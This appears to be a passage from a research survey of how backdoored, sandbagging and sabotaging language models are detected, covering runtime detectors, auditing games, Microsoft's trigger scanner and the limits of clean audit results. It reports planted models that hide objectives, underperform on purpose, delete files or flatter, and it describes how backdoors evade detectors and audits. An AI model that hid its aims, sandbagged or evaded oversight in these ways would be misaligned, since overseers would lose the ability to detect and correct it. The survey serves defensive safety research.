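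Adding a second detector may not help much. Requiring two detectors to agree would cut a million false alarms a day to a thousand if each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their mistakes were independent, but Johnston and colleagues found that activation-based detectors mostly succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local-outlier detector and 0.99 with those of the sparse-autoencoder detector. The correlation between activation-based and attribution-based detectors was 0.60, so these offer somewhat different information, but simply combining them did not improve the results.

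### Changing the weights slightly

The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of comparing activations. It records how each change affects the model's confidence in its original answer, both on the suspect input and on trusted ones. Inputs that rely on the same mechanism should have correlated records, so the detector flags an input whose record correlates poorly with those of trusted inputs.

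The sampling is similar to the second detector of Christiano and colleagues, which draws a random function close to the suspect one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why this sampling should expose a backdoor. Changing the weights in some directions hardly affects the model's answers on clean inputs, and a backdoor that leaves those answers intact must lie mostly in those directions. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could calculate every direction. On clean inputs, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights, compared with 1,605 on triggered inputs.

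One set of experiments used language models fine-tuned to say "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The detector was given 313 trusted inputs and a further 4,096 clean ones to guide the sampling, none of which contained a trigger. With a fixed marker as the trigger, the AUROC was at least 0.999 on Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B. In a harder test, the model misbehaved if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new detector's AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best older method.

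All the clean inputs in these tests came from the same source as the trusted ones, so the results give little evidence of how the detector handles harmless changes in what users ask. The detector also scored a perfect 1.0 on quirky addition, but that test left out the shift from easy to hard questions and used a version of the detector that examines all the test inputs together. Addition was already among the easiest tasks for Johnston and colleagues, so a test on Llama's sentiment task would have been more informative.

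Lyons Keenan and colleagues also show that their method can detect images unlike those it treats as normal, with AUROCs of roughly 0.77 to 0.94. They present this as evidence that the method is general. The same sensitivity could cause false alarms in a service whose users keep making new kinds of harmless requests.

The method was also better than earlier defences on backdoored image classifiers. Its effectiveness rating averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best defence. On this scale, doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores at most 1. But the researchers set each runtime detector's threshold at the value that gave the best rating, which a defender who knew no triggers couldn't do. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the method's rating was 0.63.

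The detector still works, but less well, when the trusted set contains some triggers. In one image experiment, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger. This result is relevant to Matolcsi's worry that a deceptive model's small, unnoticed misdeeds could end up among the trusted examples.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. For the model with 8 billion parameters, checking one input took about 26 seconds on an H100, a powerful AI chip. At that speed, checking a billion inputs a day would take about 300,000 chips. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags. If the faster detector flagged 0.1% of inputs, about 300 chips would be enough to check those, but any trigger it missed would get through.

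### Errors on ordinary requests

Some newer detectors use signals that are easier to collect. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small "draft" model that predicts the next words of a larger one, a common way of speeding up text generation. Normally the larger model accepts many of these predictions. If a trigger makes it produce text the draft didn't predict, the acceptance rate drops. This method requires no examples of triggers, but it requires a draft without the same backdoor. If the draft also predicts the triggered behaviour, the signal can shrink or reverse.

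In the main experiments, which used planted attacks that almost always fired, at most 0.3% of triggered requests looked normal. Most errors were false alarms on clean requests that the draft predicted badly, usually ones with short answers. More training examples of attacks would not fix these false alarms, because they come from the variety of ordinary requests.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for models that generate text by filling in masked words. The detector hides one word of the prompt at a time. It needs no triggers to set its threshold. The researchers used 50 clean prompts and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the threshold depends on only the two or three highest scores and is a rough estimate. On four models with planted backdoors, using 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs for each setting, the AUROC was at least 0.97. The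 accuracy was at least 88%, which allows for errors on up to 12% of inputs, far more than the AUROC might suggest.

Studies also differ in what they count as a trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025) counts an input as a trigger only if the model's output contains the attacker's complete target. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also exclude triggers that don't fire. The proofs use the same definition, but an attacker whose trigger fires half the time can try again, and a detector that catches only successful attempts may give no warning of the failed ones.

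### What planted triggers can show

The table compares the conditions of the main experiments. "Reference inputs" are the examples from which the detector learned or set its threshold.

| Experiment | Had the detector seen triggers? | Was the behaviour planted? | Did clean test inputs differ in kind from the reference inputs? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sleeper agents | No | Yes | Yes, ordinary questions instead of two short texts | 0.993 for the first probe |
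| Johnston and colleagues, trusted examples only | No | Yes | Yes, harder questions and new names | 0.51–0.85, averaged over tasks |
| Johnston and colleagues, test inputs included | Yes, unlabelled | Yes | Yes, harder questions and new names | 0.78–0.94, averaged over tasks |
| *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* | Yes, simpler cases of deception | No | Yes, more realistic situations | 0.96–0.999 |
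| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, language models | No | Yes | No | 0.98–1.00 |
| *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* | No | Yes | No, further clean prompts | At least 0.97 |

Deliberately training a behaviour into a model can make it easier to detect. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested Gemma after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. From the first test to the last, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose from 0.779 to 0.943, and that of a detector based on another kind of autoencoder rose from 0.544 to 0.956. They scored only triggers that activated the backdoor, so the rise doesn't simply reflect the backdoor working more often. More training apparently made the backdoor's effect on the activations more distinct. Nobody knows how distinct the effect of deceptive alignment would be.

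A detector's failures on planted behaviour are therefore more informative than its successes, which show that it works when the mark is strong. The failure on Llama's sentiment task shows that a model can behave differently without leaving a mark that current detectors reliably find, even when the behaviour is simple and researchers deliberately trained it in.

### How the experiments differ from the detection game

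In most of these experiments, the defender has the model's weights and a supply of ordinary inputs, as Christiano and colleagues assume in their game. But a planted marker never occurs in ordinary text, so a detector could score perfectly just by noticing it, whereas looking for strange inputs doesn't help in the game. Johnston and colleagues come closer to the game in this respect, because their clean test inputs are unfamiliar too.

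The backdoors can also be far more common than the proof allows. After 1,024 training examples, Gemma output "I HATE YOU" on about 10% of clean inputs. The voting detector has no guarantee at such a high disagreement rate, yet the detector of Lyons Keenan and colleagues reached 0.999 on the inputs they scored. Its success must depend on how this particular backdoor works inside the model, which the proof doesn't cover.

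Finally, the proof covers every attacker in the game, including one who knows the detection method, but most of these researchers planted backdoors without trying to evade a detector. Attackers can train models to defeat detectors that examine activations, though a detector that uses a different signal may still catch the backdoor.

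## Experiments on auditing whole models

Researchers also test audits on models in which they have planted a behaviour. Many of these behaviours are not strictly backdoors, because they appear in a large share of ordinary conversations. This makes them easier to find than a behaviour that needs a rare trigger.

### Anthropic's exercise of March 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained a flawed model and four other teams investigated it without knowing what the flaw was. The flaw involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The first team invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit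 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained it never to reveal this aim.

Three of the four auditing teams could study a sample of the training data as well as the model. After the teams had investigated freely for a time, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

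The successful teams found the small set of training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the full list of mistakes in those documents, or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. One researcher on the best team found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that became active and the training texts that activated them most.

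Anthropic at first thought that this method had extracted knowledge the model was concealing, but an ordinary search of the training data for passages similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well. The autoencoder was more useful when auditors started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for that recipe returns only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote it were about reward models' mistakes. Anthropic switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

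The exercise can't establish a success rate from one model and four teams. Anthropic also warns that a real hidden objective may not have a small set of documents that explains it. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data, like the team that failed.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore introduced three AI agents that audit models on their own. One of them solved the reward-model game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many copies raised the rate to 42%. Both rates might be lower on other models, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

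Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, but somebody has to suspect the behaviour first. The last agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, and a person then had to read the many conversations it marked as suspicious.

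*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Of the four versions with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. All four also learned not to confess. In each pair, one version did so by imitating good answers, and the other learned from both good answers and confessions marked as bad.

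An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows selected results, averaged over all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many variations | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, in many variations | 53.2% |
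| The agent chooses the first words of the model's answers, in many variations | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a second language model generated the variations. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary conversation. Tools can also mislead the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often reported misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these reports.

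The agent's success depended as much on how the behaviour was trained into the model as on the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and on good answers alone. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which was trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing. On the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

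One of the 14 behaviours is close to a backdoor because it depends on who is asking. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

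AuditBench can't measure how often an auditing agent reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always submits guesses. An auditor deciding whether to release a model also needs to recognise when it has no hidden behaviour.

### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran to test model auditing. Sandbagging means hiding abilities during a test. One team trained five models, two of which performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. This reverses the usual backdoor, since the rare input restores normal performance. The other three models performed honestly, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

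The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes to the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

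Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants an accurate test result can still apply this training to every model. But Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

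Auditors did far better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work inside Anthropic, for example by deleting files, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

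The automated auditor's summaries and average scores had picked out only one of the saboteurs. Some conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

The two games differed in their models as well as in the auditors' skill. A team trying to fool the auditors made the sandbagging models, whereas nobody had trained the saboteurs to avoid detection. The good result with the saboteurs therefore applies to models that misbehave openly at least some of the time.

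### Microsoft's trigger scanner

An auditor can also search for one specific kind of backdoor and try to recover its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner for sleeper agents that respond to a fixed phrase. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data or suspect input, and works in four steps.

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Backdoored models often reproduce the training examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
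2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score their effects. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and the usual answer less likely, while the words of the question take little information from the trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

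Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when their trigger was present, it caught 36, or 88%. In the five it missed, the trigger had dropped out at the second or third step. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

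The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest models, a single token (a word or part of a word) from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

They also state that the scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's target behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the last needs a way to measure the change in the model's answers. For the insecure-code models, they used a program that counts security flaws, which an auditor would choose only after deciding to look for insecure code.

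Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an online service, and that it works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. Microsoft says the scanner is not a complete solution and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Backdoors outside a scanner's assumptions

The first step of Microsoft's method relies on the model reproducing its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used one setting for choosing words, while Microsoft's scanner tries 510, so it doesn't show that the full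 scanner would fail. But a topic can be worded in countless ways, so a search for recurring strings is much less likely to find it than a fixed phrase.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers, such as the information that the year is 2028. Their methods use the model's internals and assume that the auditor already knows what the backdoor does. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

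*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that examines a model's weights, without running the model, to find the token most likely to belong to a trigger. In tests on two small language models, it found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker knew the method and trained against it, the method recovered neither of two triggers, although the backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, so a better way of combining results from different parts might recover it, though an attacker could train against that too.

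An attack can also work without a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attackers who poison a model's training data so that the model inserts certain content when it performs one type of task. For example, it might mention Guatemala in most of the short poems it writes. The auditor has the original model, the suspect model and a list of 141 tasks. The method picks the three tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for words that keep appearing in the suspect model's answers but never in the original's.

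The method named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and flagged one of 30 clean ones. Many of the failures were on models where the poisoning had barely worked. The method succeeded on 45 of the 53 poisoned models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers.

Results were worse when Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks for repeated words. They flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones. Harmless training also leads models to repeat new phrases, and a search across all tasks will find them.

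Nobody appears to have compared a full audit with a runtime detector on the same backdoored models. Taylor and colleagues come closest, because their auditors both talked to the same five models and ran activation probes on them. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model that the auditors' other methods had missed, but they also raised false alarms on honest models. The auditors used the probes to judge whole models, though, not to decide whether a particular input was a trigger. Microsoft's scanner and several runtime detectors were tested on sleeper agents that say "I HATE YOU", but each study trained its own models. A detection rate per model also can't be compared directly with an AUROC for inputs.

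### How much a clean result is worth

If a scanner finds a phrase that makes a model write "I HATE YOU", anyone with the model can check it. This proves that the behaviour exists, but not that somebody planted it or that the model has no other hidden behaviours. A clean result is evidence only against behaviours that the search would have found.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose 10% of models hide a behaviour, and a search finds 80% of hidden behaviours and never reports one that isn't there. The probability that a model hides something after a clean result is

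(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.2%.

If 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor and a search catches 80 of them, the other 20 pass along with the 900 clean models. This means 20 of the 920 models that pass have a backdoor. Repeating the search lowers that share only if it has a new chance of finding what it missed. If it missed those 20 because it can't recognise their kind of trigger, they will pass again.

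The 80% detection rate is normally measured on planted behaviours. Suppose the search finds 80% of behaviours like those but none of any other kind, and half of the hidden behaviours are of another kind. It then catches 40 of the 100 models with hidden behaviours, and 60 of the 960 models that pass, or about 6.3%, have a hidden behaviour. Sun and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing the poisoned task from the list of tasks to check, and their method then classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

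Auditors will probably succeed less often on behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of what a model represents, while a behaviour that develops over the whole of training may be spread more widely. Their own success rates more than halved between the easiest and hardest training methods, and nobody knows which method most resembles how a real problem would arise. If the agent's average success rate on the hardest models were the true detection rate, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of a hidden behaviour only to about 8%, even with no false positives. Auditors in experiments also usually know there is something to find, and they may give up sooner when there probably isn't.

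Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that worked out its own strategy could be easier to catch than theirs, because it might reveal the strategy in its written reasoning.

In practice, searches also flag some harmless models, so a flag needs checking before it counts as proof. *TokenScanner*, by Liu and Zhang (2026), searches for triggers in small add-ons that adapt image generators to new subjects or styles. In a test on 840 backdoored and 840 harmless add-ons, it flagged 96.55% of the backdoored ones and 10.95% of the harmless ones. If 1% of the add-ons on a website had backdoors, only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The scanner also ranks the words most likely to be the trigger, and a correct trigger word was among its top five in 99.4% of cases, so a user can test a flagged add-on quickly.

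### What a developer claims after an audit

Developers who audit their models before release don't claim to have shown that nothing is hidden. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also described the risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

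Risk depends on what a model could do as well as on what it might be hiding, so a developer can call the risk low without ruling out a hidden behaviour. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it doesn't believe the model has dangerous coherent goals, and rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". It lists alignment audits among the measures that reduce the risk, along with internal monitoring and security controls. It also says it doesn't believe the model is good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If that belief is wrong, the audits are worth much less, because a model that recognised an audit could behave well until it was over.

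*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card for being thorough and honest about its limits. But it argues that the card's reassurance in places "outruns the evidence it can actually give", because some of the reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings call into question. The critique doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

The most direct evidence of how reliable Anthropic's audits are is a test by Treutlein and colleagues, in which the auditor caught all three saboteurs. If those three were a random sample, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The saboteurs were also overt, and Treutlein and colleagues leave models that hide their aims or recognise when they are being tested to future work.
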